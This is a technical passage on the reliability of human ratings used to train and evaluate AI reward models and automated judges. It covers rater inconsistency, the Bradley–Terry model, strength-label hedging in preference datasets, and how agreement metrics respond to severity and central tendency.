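Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before working out how to combine them. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Political scientists call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. The face-saving "neither/nor" answers in the British survey described earlier are an example.

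The researchers distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Constructed preferences contain some information, but they might change with the wording or context. The researchers also distinguish both from genuine preferences and from measurement artifacts, such as a high score for an answer the rater didn't read.

PRISM wasn't designed to repeat items, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person. They report that the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

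The rate of inconsistency is hard to determine from their figures. An appendix counts 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, and the scores differ by at least 15 points in 55% of them. The main text reports that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which fits this larger count much better than the 683 pairs. PRISM participants had little reason to type the same prompt dozens of times, but every turn gave them two to four answers to one prompt. Most of the 43,933 pairs are therefore probably different answers to the same prompt, which a careful rater should often score differently.

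Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer, and 44 of those also came from the same chatbot. The researchers sorted these 44 cases by judging what kind of content each contained, how good the answer was, how the scores differed, whether reasonable standards conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference.

| Category | Cases | Average difference in score | Example |
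|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A correct answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A chatbot that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

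All 44 cases were selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points. The 57% that the researchers classified as non-attitudes is a share of those cases, not of all PRISM ratings, and they acknowledge that the analysis can't show how common non-attitudes are. Estimating that would require knowing how many identical answers received similar scores both times. The cases may also not be independent, since three different scores for one greeting make three inconsistent pairs.

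The sorting also relies on the debatable judgment that nobody could plausibly have a preference about greetings and other generic exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues had already made this judgment when they classified all 18 inconsistencies on such exchanges as non-attitudes, yet they regard the pattern as support for their categories. A rater might score the same greeting 100 because it is polite and 10 because it is useless, and the inconsistency would then reflect a constructed preference.

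Their evidence from PluriHarms concerns wording. In three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. These two prompts may not be fully equivalent, however, since raters gave the first an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7.

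### Whether other answers on the screen explain a changed score

Contrast with neighbouring answers could make a person score the same answer differently. In the circle experiment described earlier, contrast moved average ratings by more than two points out of ten. That would be enough to create many 15-point differences on PRISM's scale, although the effect should be weaker there because raters weren't asked for relative ratings.

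None of the features that Ghafouri and colleagues used to sort the 44 cases describes the other answers on the screen. A rater who always prefers answer A to answer B would still look inconsistent in this analysis if their scores for both depended on the other answers shown.

Some of the repeated answers may have appeared side by side. After the first turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same chatbot, and short replies could easily be identical. In one published case, a chatbot's reply to a thank-you message mentions tips on investing money and received scores of 100 and 50. The same person probably didn't have two separate conversations in which both the message and the reply matched word for word. PRISM records which conversation each score came from, so a researcher could check this.

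If both copies were on one screen, the different scores still can't reflect a difference in quality, but they wouldn't show whether opinions last. The participant may have wanted to pick a winner, or rated one copy and ignored the other. A score of exactly 50 appears in four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues describe in detail. Raters couldn't see the numbers, so they should rarely land on 50 by hand. If the slider started in the middle, some of these scores may come from sliders that nobody moved.

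Neighbouring answers are unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency. People who rated the reactor prompts in PluriHarms scored requests rather than competing answers, and some still gave similar requests very different scores. Carry-over from earlier prompts might have contributed, but the effect measured in the translation data was far too small to move a score from 100 to 0.

### Whether high scores only look consistent

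For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated a measure of consistency for every rater. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores.

A ratio of 1 means a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random, and a low ratio is supposed to indicate stable preferences. Raters with lower ratios tended to give higher scores (the correlation between ratio and average score was −0.65), and the more consistent half of raters scored 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers conclude that unstable ratings make content look less harmful.

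The ratio has a basic weakness, because prompts on one theme can deserve very different scores. Li and colleagues created prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and a thoughtful rater should score a mild question about self-harm differently from a dangerous one. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt that mentions self-harm will have a lower ratio than one who reads each prompt carefully.

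High scorers may also look consistent because the scale stops at 100. Dividing by each rater's own variance fixes this when someone scores nearly everything between 90 and 100, because both variances are small and the ratio stays near 1. But the problem remains when only the harmful themes reach the top of the scale.

Suppose five prompts in a theme deserve scores of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and a rater's other five prompts deserve 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. One rater gives exactly these scores. Another holds the same opinions but adds 20 points to each score, up to the maximum of 100.

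| Rater | Scores within the theme | Variance within the theme | Variance of all ten scores | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 250 | 1,222 | 0.20 |
| High-scoring | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 80 | 957 | 0.08 |

The second rater appears more than twice as consistent only because three scores have reached the maximum. For a theme made up of the five milder prompts, the effect would be slightly reversed, with ratios of 0.20 and 0.26. The limit of the scale could therefore explain some of the relationship between consistency and high scores, but how much depends on how many themes have scores near the maximum.

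The bottom of the scale can have the same effect. In one of the three supposedly equivalent pairs, both prompts asked about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and each had an average harm score of 6.2. Only 5% of raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% and 24% for the other pairs. This may be only because nearly everyone put both prompts close to 0.

### The effect of filtering raters

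Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To calculate this, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. They did this with all the raters, with only the more consistent half, and with only the less consistent half.

According to their appendix, the label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The reported figure seems to add the two comparisons together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Filtering out the less consistent raters therefore appears to have changed only 11.3% of the labels.

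These changes don't show that the filtered labels are better. The consistent half of raters also gives higher scores, so keeping only that half will tend to move borderline prompts above 50 even if those raters' opinions are no sounder. A more informative test would match the two groups on average score before comparing their labels. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or down-weighting raters in this way improves a reward model.

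Filtering out people with high ratios could also remove some of the most attentive raters, because the ratio may partly measure how carefully someone distinguishes between mild and serious prompts. The researchers found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by screening people in advance.

### Whether better noise models would be enough

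One objection is that statistical models can already handle inconsistent raters by estimating an offset, a slope and a noise level for each rater, and giving less weight to the noisier ones. Ghafouri and colleagues make two replies.

They first argue that different problems need different remedies. They would exclude non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and repair the instrument or screen raters when people misuse the scale. A noise model with more parameters would treat all three problems as varying amounts of error, so it couldn't distinguish a response that contains no information from one that is informative only if the wording stays the same.

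The second reply is that inconsistency in PluriHarms wasn't random, because the less consistent raters gave lower harm scores. This is less convincing, because a personal offset is designed to capture this kind of difference, and a model can allow a rater's offset and noise to be related. Gantt and colleagues' 2020 slider model gave each rater an offset and a measure of how variable their answers were, and the two were weakly correlated (0.24).

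The first reply points to a real limit of shrinkage, because better prediction doesn't show that ratings express preferences, especially when most of the improvement comes from the offset. Someone who drags every slider to about 70 without reading has no opinions, but Raj's method would estimate a high offset and a slope near zero for that person and then predict their future scores accurately.

The same doubt applies to a result in *PluriHarms*. When Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 prompts, it predicted that person's other scores with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when the examples were group averages. Some of this improvement could come from learning whether the person tends to give high or low numbers.

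Ghafouri and colleagues also reject careless rating as the explanation. They say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. However, someone who passed an attention check earlier in a session may still not have read a particular greeting or moved its slider.

Other evidence suggests that people's preferences are fairly stable but far from fixed. In *PRISM-X*, participants both rated and ranked four conversations. Their top-rated conversation was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They gave both answers in the same short session, so a change of taste over months can't explain the differences, though tied ratings may explain some of them.

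In the same study, 92% of returning participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because participants saw their own words before saying whether they agreed, which invites acquiescence. When offered the chance to edit the text, 47% did, although most changes were small.

### Planned repeats

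Deliberately showing raters some answers twice could test both views. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, preferably in a different session and with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

They estimate that judging one person's consistency takes 15–20 repeated items. If 5–8% of items were repeats, that person would have to rate roughly 200 to 400 items. PRISM participants gave about 46 scores each, so 15 repeats would have made up about a third of their scores. In a dataset like PRISM, a few repeats per person could show how noisy the ratings are overall, but they wouldn't be enough to justify excluding individuals.

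Repeated ratings would also show what causes the typical error of 23 points that remains after shrinkage. If people scored the same answer nearly the same each time, most of that error would come from preferences that the reward model had missed and a better model could learn. If their scores varied by 20 points or more, no method could predict a single rating much more accurately.

An evaluator could separate unstable opinions from the influence of other answers by repeating some items with the same neighbours and others with new ones. A rater whose scores change only when the neighbours change is making relative judgments, but one whose scores change even when the whole screen is the same probably has no firm opinion or isn't paying attention. A "cannot judge" option would help to distinguish lack of opinion from inattention, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering one without penalising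 raters who use it.

Even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that a rating measures the right thing. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another "comforting", both will pass every repeated-item check while scoring different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, and asking separately about specific qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

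## Choosing between two answers: do comparisons remove rating bias from reward models?

People who can't decide whether an answer deserves 60 or 80 points can often still say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore often train reward models on comparisons instead of scores. A well-known early example is Meta's Llama 2 family of language models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that raters wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose one and labelled their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons.

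The choice removes a rater's severity, but the strength label lets hedging back in.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength, and the probability that it wins is its share of the two answers' combined strength. Reward models write the strength as exp(r), where r is the answer's score, so

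probability that answer 1 wins = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂).

The last step only rewrites the formula using σ, the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%.

In training, the reward model scores both answers, and the loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the answer the rater chose and r₂ is the score of the other. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

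A rater's offset cancels because only the difference between the scores matters:

(offset + r₁) − (offset + r₂) = r₁ − r₂.

Suppose two answers have qualities of 5 and 4. A harsh rater with an offset of −1 would score them 4 and 3, and a lenient rater with an offset of +1 would score them 6 and 5. Both see a difference of 1. The offsets cancel only when the same person judges both answers. If a developer instead compares the harsh rater's 4 for the better answer with the lenient rater's 5 for the worse one, the worse answer is ranked higher.

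Central tendency also drops out of a simple choice, since the rater gives no number that could stay near the middle.

### Position, carry-over and ties

A preference for one position doesn't cancel, because it favours only one of the answers. Analysts can add it to the model as a constant h:

log odds of choosing answer 1 = r₁ − r₂ + h.

*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) gives sporting examples of such effects, including home-field advantage and playing white in chess.

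NVIDIA's preference data show a small imbalance of this kind. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and had no overall preference in the rest. If the answers in the two positions were equally good on average, h would be about 0.13 in favour of the second. But stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The same raters had also scored each answer for helpfulness, and the second answer scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Showing each pair in reverse order to a random half of the raters would distinguish an effect of position from a difference in quality.

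Carry-over cancels only if it affects both answers equally. In the yes/no tasks described earlier, raters tended to avoid repeating their last answer. Someone who has just chosen "first" several times might similarly lean towards "second". Earlier pairs could also change the strength label, since an ordinary difference may seem slight after a pair with one very bad answer. Random ordering spreads these errors out but doesn't remove them.

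Raters also differ in how large a difference they need before they stop calling a pair a tie. A model by Davidson, which *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) sets out, gives the three outcomes these relative weights:

- answer 1 wins: exp(r₁)
- answer 2 wins: exp(r₂)
- tie: ν × exp((r₁ + r₂)/2)

A higher ν (the Greek letter nu) means more ties. Suppose answer 1 scores 2 points higher than answer 2. A rater with a ν of 1 calls it a tie 24% of the time, and a rater with a ν of 4 does 56% of the time. When they do choose, both pick answer 1 about seven times as often as answer 2. Under this model, discarding ties therefore doesn't distort the ranking, but it loses more than half of the second rater's judgments on this pair.

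The model was designed for ties between nearly equal competitors. It doesn't fit raters who call a tie because they can't check either answer, since they may do so even when one answer is much better.

Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to stop raters from staying neutral. Raters could only mark one answer as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or reject both as invalid. Raters who would have hedged by choosing a tie can still hedge by choosing "slightly better". Ties also remained in the data. After the researchers averaged several raters' labels and rounded the result, 22% of pairs had an overall preference of zero, and they excluded these pairs from training.

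### How hedging weakens the training signal

Developers use strength labels in several ways. Meta subtracted a margin, m, from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m).

Stronger labels get larger margins, so the reward model has to separate the two answers further. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four labels. With a score gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 when the margin is 0, 0.69 when it is 1, and 2.13 when it is 3. A rater who always hedges with "slightly better" therefore sends a weaker signal than a bold rater with the same opinion.

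NVIDIA's scaled loss instead multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, as if stronger preferences appeared more often in the data. A soft-label loss treats the label as a probability. For instance, "slightly better" could mean the preferred answer should win 75% of the time, a score gap of 1.10, and "much better" could mean 95%, a gap of 2.94.

The table shows how strongly one comparison pushes the model to widen an existing gap of 1, measured by how fast the loss falls as the gap grows.

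| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 1, 2 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Scaled by 1, 2 or 3 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Soft label of 75%, 85% or 95% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only the plain loss gives the hedger and the bold rater equal influence. The bold rater has three times as much influence with the scaled loss, and more than ten times as much with these soft labels.

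Hedging would do little harm if everyone did it equally. Under the scaled loss, for example, all the training updates would shrink by the same factor, which a developer could offset by training in larger steps. Hedging can do harm when hedgers and bold raters judge different material. If programmers label boldly and lawyers hedge, the reward model will learn more from the coding comparisons and may separate good from bad code more sharply than good from bad legal advice.

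### Possible hedging in NVIDIA's data

The later NVIDIA dataset shows a difference that could come from such habits. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The company Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and another company, Translated, supplied those for prompts in languages other than English. Scale AI's raters mostly gave overall preferences around "better" for one side or the other, while the preferences of Translated's raters clustered near zero.

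The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, ShareGPT, may have been easier, so the answers differed less. Neither explanation fits all of the data. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, where preferences clustered near zero. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet raters' preferences on them didn't cluster near zero. Having both companies' raters judge some of the same pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the raters.

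The multilingual comparisons were still useful. A reward model trained on them alone scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, while one trained on the other three groups scored 79.9%. On JudgeBench, a similar test, the first model scored 69.4% and the second 73.7%. A model trained on all four groups scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, lower than either separate model on both tests. The researchers point to differences in how much the models favoured long and heavily formatted answers, though mixing different labelling habits could also have contributed.

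With NVIDIA's method of combining labels, the recorded strength of a preference also depends on how most of the raters use the scale. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three labels closest to one another. Suppose four raters share the same opinion of a pair, but three call the preferred answer "slightly better" and one calls it "much better". The method discards the "much better" label as an outlier, and the pair counts as "slightly better". If three of the four had said "much better" instead, the pair would count as "much better", even with no difference in opinion.

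This filtering also makes raters appear to agree more than they did. In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.878 after the researchers removed outliers, pairs with large disagreements and pairs whose ratings averaged to zero.

### Do strength labels improve reward models?

Strength labels are informative on average. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons labelled "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those labelled "negligibly better/unsure". In data from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people repeated 75 comparisons in a later session. They chose the same side again 73.9% of the time when they had first said "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had said "slightly better". With so few repeats, chance could explain that difference.

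The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons. That gives clearer test cases, but it excludes nearly all comparisons from people who rarely use the strongest label.

Experiments on training with strength labels have had mixed results. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models on the same data with three different losses and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The plain and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. Chance error in each figure is at least half a percentage point, so the improvement is only suggestive.

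Afsharrad and colleagues had the reward model learn thresholds on the score gap that mark where each label begins and ends. If the thresholds were 0.3, 1 and 2, for example, a gap of 0.8 would fall in the range for "slightly better" and a gap of 1.5 in the range for "better". A rater may still choose a different label, because the model allows for random error. These thresholds work like those in the Rasch model described earlier, except that they divide the difference between two answers instead of the quality of one. In the version that worked best, the thresholds for preferring the second answer mirror those for preferring the first.

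Afsharrad and colleagues compared this version with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, using two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. This version had the highest average in seven of the 12 comparisons. The ranking of the other three losses varied. With HelpSteer2 data, the margin loss scored higher than the scaled loss on RewardBench when the base model was Llama (0.802 and 0.757), but lower when the base model was Mistral (0.749 and 0.800). The best way to use strength labels may therefore depend on the model as much as on the raters.

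They also compared learned thresholds with the plain loss for one base model. With learned thresholds, the model made 282 errors on RewardBench instead of 433, which is better evidence that the labels help. The researchers emphasise that the average size of the errors fell by 87%, from 3.827 to 0.501. This figure is harder to interpret, because multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 10 makes its errors 10 times as large without changing any of its choices. The training method penalised large thresholds, which probably kept the scores of the model with learned thresholds small.

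To test the effect of raters' habits, the researchers shifted between 25% and 100% of the labels by one level. The average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. Learned thresholds can therefore adapt if everyone becomes more cautious. But all raters share the same thresholds, and the test didn't make particular people hedge on particular subjects. If a group of lawyers rates cautiously, a model with shared thresholds could still wrongly learn that legal answers differ little.

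### Correcting for each rater's hedging

One option is to ignore strength labels and use the share of raters who prefer each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side. If two raters choose answer 1, one chooses answer 2 and one calls a tie, answer 1 gets 2.5 of 4 votes, or a soft label of 62.5%. "Slightly better" and "much better" each count as one vote, but a rater who often calls ties still pulls the label towards 50%. The method needs several raters for every pair.

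*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares strength labels only within the same rater's work. Training ranks some of a rater's comparisons, with those labelled "clear" above those labelled "slight", and teaches the reward model to give higher-ranked comparisons larger score gaps, all in favour of the chosen answer. If a rater always says "slight", there is nothing to rank, and each comparison has the same effect as in the plain Bradley–Terry model. That rater's labels provide no information about strength, but they don't reduce the rater's influence.

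The researchers tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared chatbot answers and four people judged each pair. Ranking pairs by stated strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points over the plain model, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Ranking them by how many of the four raters agreed raised it by 3.0 points. Agreement was therefore a better guide to strength than people's own labels, perhaps because it doesn't depend on any one person's idea of "slight".

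This result leaves open whether correcting for hedging helps. MultiPref has only two strength labels, which leaves little to rank, and Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test the same labels without separating the raters. They did make that comparison in a simulation, where response speed signaled the strength of a preference and some raters were faster than others. The method needed 61–83% of the data to match the plain model when it separated the raters, but had only a slight advantage when it treated them as one group.

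Analysts can also give each rater their own offset and slope within the Bradley–Terry model. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) does this for clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare. It limits the slopes to between 0.5 and 2 to reduce noise without removing most of the differences between experts.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

Collecting both scores and comparisons for the same answers would show how much error rater offsets cause, if offsets were the only reason the two differed. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for 500 pairs of chatbot answers in *Peering Through Preferences*. Thirteen crowd workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the answers in pairs, with ties allowed. For each pair, the researchers combined the judgments of three people from each group.

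| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: answer 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: answer 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave different results for about 59% of pairs. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other a preference. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of all pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same answer about 66% of the time.

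Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth person's comparisons matched those of three others. They gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1%, so 59% is a poor estimate of the damage caused by scores. The format could still have an effect, because two sets of combined judgments should agree better than one person does with a group.

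The researchers also asked people to score both answers side by side, using the same scale as before. These scores disagreed with the earlier separate scores on 58% of pairs. The researchers attribute the disagreement to people paying attention to different qualities when they see both answers, but noise could produce the same result.

HelpSteer2-Preference reports a more favourable result. The same raters scored both answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4 and then compared them, and the difference in scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Doing both tasks in succession probably made raters more consistent. Even so, 45.5% of pairs with equal scores had an overall preference for one answer, so comparisons revealed differences too small for a five-point scale to capture.

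The format of an evaluation can also affect which reward model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to choose the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, that lead disappeared, with gains of 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. The score-trained model's small lead isn't reliable, because there were only 553 prompts and chance alone could shift a win rate by about 2 points.

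### The case for keeping scores

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that scores can be useful beyond their order even if raters' scales are arbitrary, contrary to what many researchers believe. In their simplest case, there are two items, and two raters each score a different one. Neither rater has seen both items, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than a coin toss.

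The proof mainly assumes that items are assigned to raters at random and that each rater would give the better item a higher score. The raters' scales can otherwise differ in any way, even if an adversary chooses them to be as confusing as possible. The simplest version also assumes that scores have no noise, but Wang and Shah extend the result to noisy scores.

Their rule usually picks the item with the higher score, and does so more often when the gap between the scores is larger. It picks that item with probability (1 + w)/2, where w rises with the gap from 0 towards 1, for example w = gap/(1 + gap).

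In an example from *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (Wang and Shah, 2020), Rater 1 would give the worse item a 1 and the better item a 5. Rater 2 is more generous and would give them a 6 and an 8. The two ways to assign the items to the raters are equally likely.

| Assignment | Worse item's score | Better item's score | Probability of picking the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 scores the worse item, rater 2 the better | 1 | 8 | (1 + 7/8)/2 ≈ 0.94 |
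| Rater 2 scores the worse item, rater 1 the better | 6 | 5 | (1 − 1/2)/2 = 0.25 |

The average is 0.59, which is better than chance. Always picking the higher score would succeed exactly half the time, because it would be right in the first assignment and wrong in the second.

The rule works because a misleading gap is always smaller than the correct gap in the other assignment. A gap is positive if it favours the better item. The two possible gaps here, 7 and −1, add up to 6, and so do the amounts by which each rater prefers the better item, 4 and 2. Since both raters prefer the better item, the sum of the gaps is always positive. The choice has to be random because no fixed rule can beat a coin toss for every possible pair of scales, as Wang and Shah also prove.

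The advantage can be tiny. If rater 2 scores each item 100 points higher than rater 1 does, and both score the better item 1 point higher than the other, the possible gaps are 101 and −99, and the rule succeeds about 50.005% of the time.

The theorem also doesn't show that scores are better than direct comparisons for training reward models. If a rater sees both answers and makes no errors, one comparison identifies the better answer. Scores have the advantage when different people see different answers, as when each visitor to a website sees only one version. Wang and Shah add that in quick crowd work, people's scores may not match their own rankings, and rankings are often easier to give. Much of the data for reward models comes from such work.

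A more practical reason to keep scores is that they can complement comparisons. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, a reward model trained only on helpfulness scores reached 93.0% on RewardBench, about the same as the 92.7% reached by a model trained on comparisons with the scaled loss. Training first on the scores and then on the comparisons gave 93.7%.

Scores also help when a developer needs to know how good an answer is in absolute terms, for example when selecting training data from many prompts. The Bradley–Terry model can't determine this, because adding 10 to the scores of all the answers to one prompt leaves every comparison unchanged. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that differences between prompts accounted for 57% of the variation in the scores of an NVIDIA reward model trained partly on comparisons, but only 2% of the variation in people's helpfulness scores for HelpSteer2. The human figure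 may be unusually low because raters saw both answers to a prompt and may have scored them relative to each other. Still, a developer who kept only the answers with the highest rewards could be selecting certain prompts rather than the best answers.

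## Human scores as the standard for automated judges

Developers who need absolute scores for thousands of outputs often use an automated judge and check it against human ratings. A judge with the same response-style biases as the human raters can then look better than a more accurate one, and how much better depends partly on how agreement is measured.

### How agreement measures react to severity and central tendency

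Suppose a person scores three outputs 3, 4 and 5. The table compares four judges' scores with that person's, using the same weighted kappa as for the news summaries.

| Judge | Scores | Correlation | Exact agreement | Mean squared gap | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the person | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses more of the scale | 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| One point harsher | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 | 0.57 |
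| Swaps two outputs | 3, 5, 4 | 0.5 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The scores of the judge that gives 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with the person's scores but match them only once. If the outputs' true qualities are 2, 4 and 6, this judge is exactly right and the person has a central tendency. The judge that copies the person's habit still gets the best result on every measure.

Exact agreement does not separate a judge's scoring habits from its mistakes. The judge that uses more of the scale and the judge that ranks the outputs wrongly each match the person's scores one time in three. The harsher judge never matches them, although it ranks the outputs perfectly.

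The mean squared gap can be split into three parts:

mean squared gap = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × person's standard deviation × judge's standard deviation × (1 − correlation).

The first part comes from severity, the second from how widely each rater spreads the scores, and the third from disagreement about the outputs themselves. Each of the last three judges in the table has only one of these problems. Only disagreement about the outputs lowers Pearson correlation, while all three problems lower weighted kappa. In practice, central tendency can also lower the correlation, because a judge that gives many different outputs a 4 no longer ranks them.

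All these measures stay the same if the person and the judge swap scores, so they can't show which of the two has the response-style bias.

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that five commonly reported measures, including Pearson and Spearman correlations, give the same number for yes/no verdicts, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence. Cohen's kappa is lower than that number whenever the judge gives yes verdicts more or less often than the human rater.

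Suppose a person passes 50 of 100 answers, and a strict judge passes 20 of those 50 and none of the others. The correlation is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4. Severity lowers both, because the judge's verdicts don't show whether it would rank the 30 answers that only the person passed above the 50 that both failed. An evaluator has to look at the counts to see which of the two was stricter.

Comparing agreement on absolute scores with rank correlation can help to separate different scoring habits from real disagreement. High rank correlation with low absolute agreement suggests different habits. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, reports both for three automated judges. The two measures were nearly identical, so the judges disagreed about the outputs themselves.

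*Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a judge's scores to correlate with the human consensus. It then checks whether the judge's kappa is close to the human average of 0.801. A judge could still do well on this second check by sharing a habit with most of the human raters.

### How human habits change which judge looks best

The exam essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* show how much severity can matter. The study placed 12 automated judges and the human scores on one Rasch scale. The judges differed in severity, as described earlier, but their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. The table compares the most lenient and the harshest judge on the 1,000-point scale. Its last two rows are calculated from the rows above them, using the split of the mean squared gap.

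| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the human scores | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Average difference from the human scores | +30 | −189 |
| Root-mean-square error | 183 | 243 |
| Error after removing the average difference | 181 | 153 |
| Error if the people had scored 100 points lower | 222 | 177 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of the 12 judges, but would have the smallest if each judge's average difference from the human scores were removed. It would also look better than Llama if the human raters had been 100 points stricter. Nobody knows how strict the raters were, because the scores came from online essay-correction platforms that didn't identify them.

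Rankings based on kappa seem less sensitive to severity. In a pre-registered test, correcting for severity changed the kappa ranking of the judges no more than chance would, but the test could have detected only large changes.

Calibrating the judges by shifting each one's scores to match the human average on 10 essays reduced their average error from 191 points to 167. Using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Before calibration, with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but a failing score from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges. Calibration on 100 essays cut this share to 10%, but 16% of all essays then had a failing human score and a passing score from Nova Lite.

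Calibration also copies any severity or leniency in the human scores. So does the method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which uses human-labelled examples to correct for a judge's error rates.

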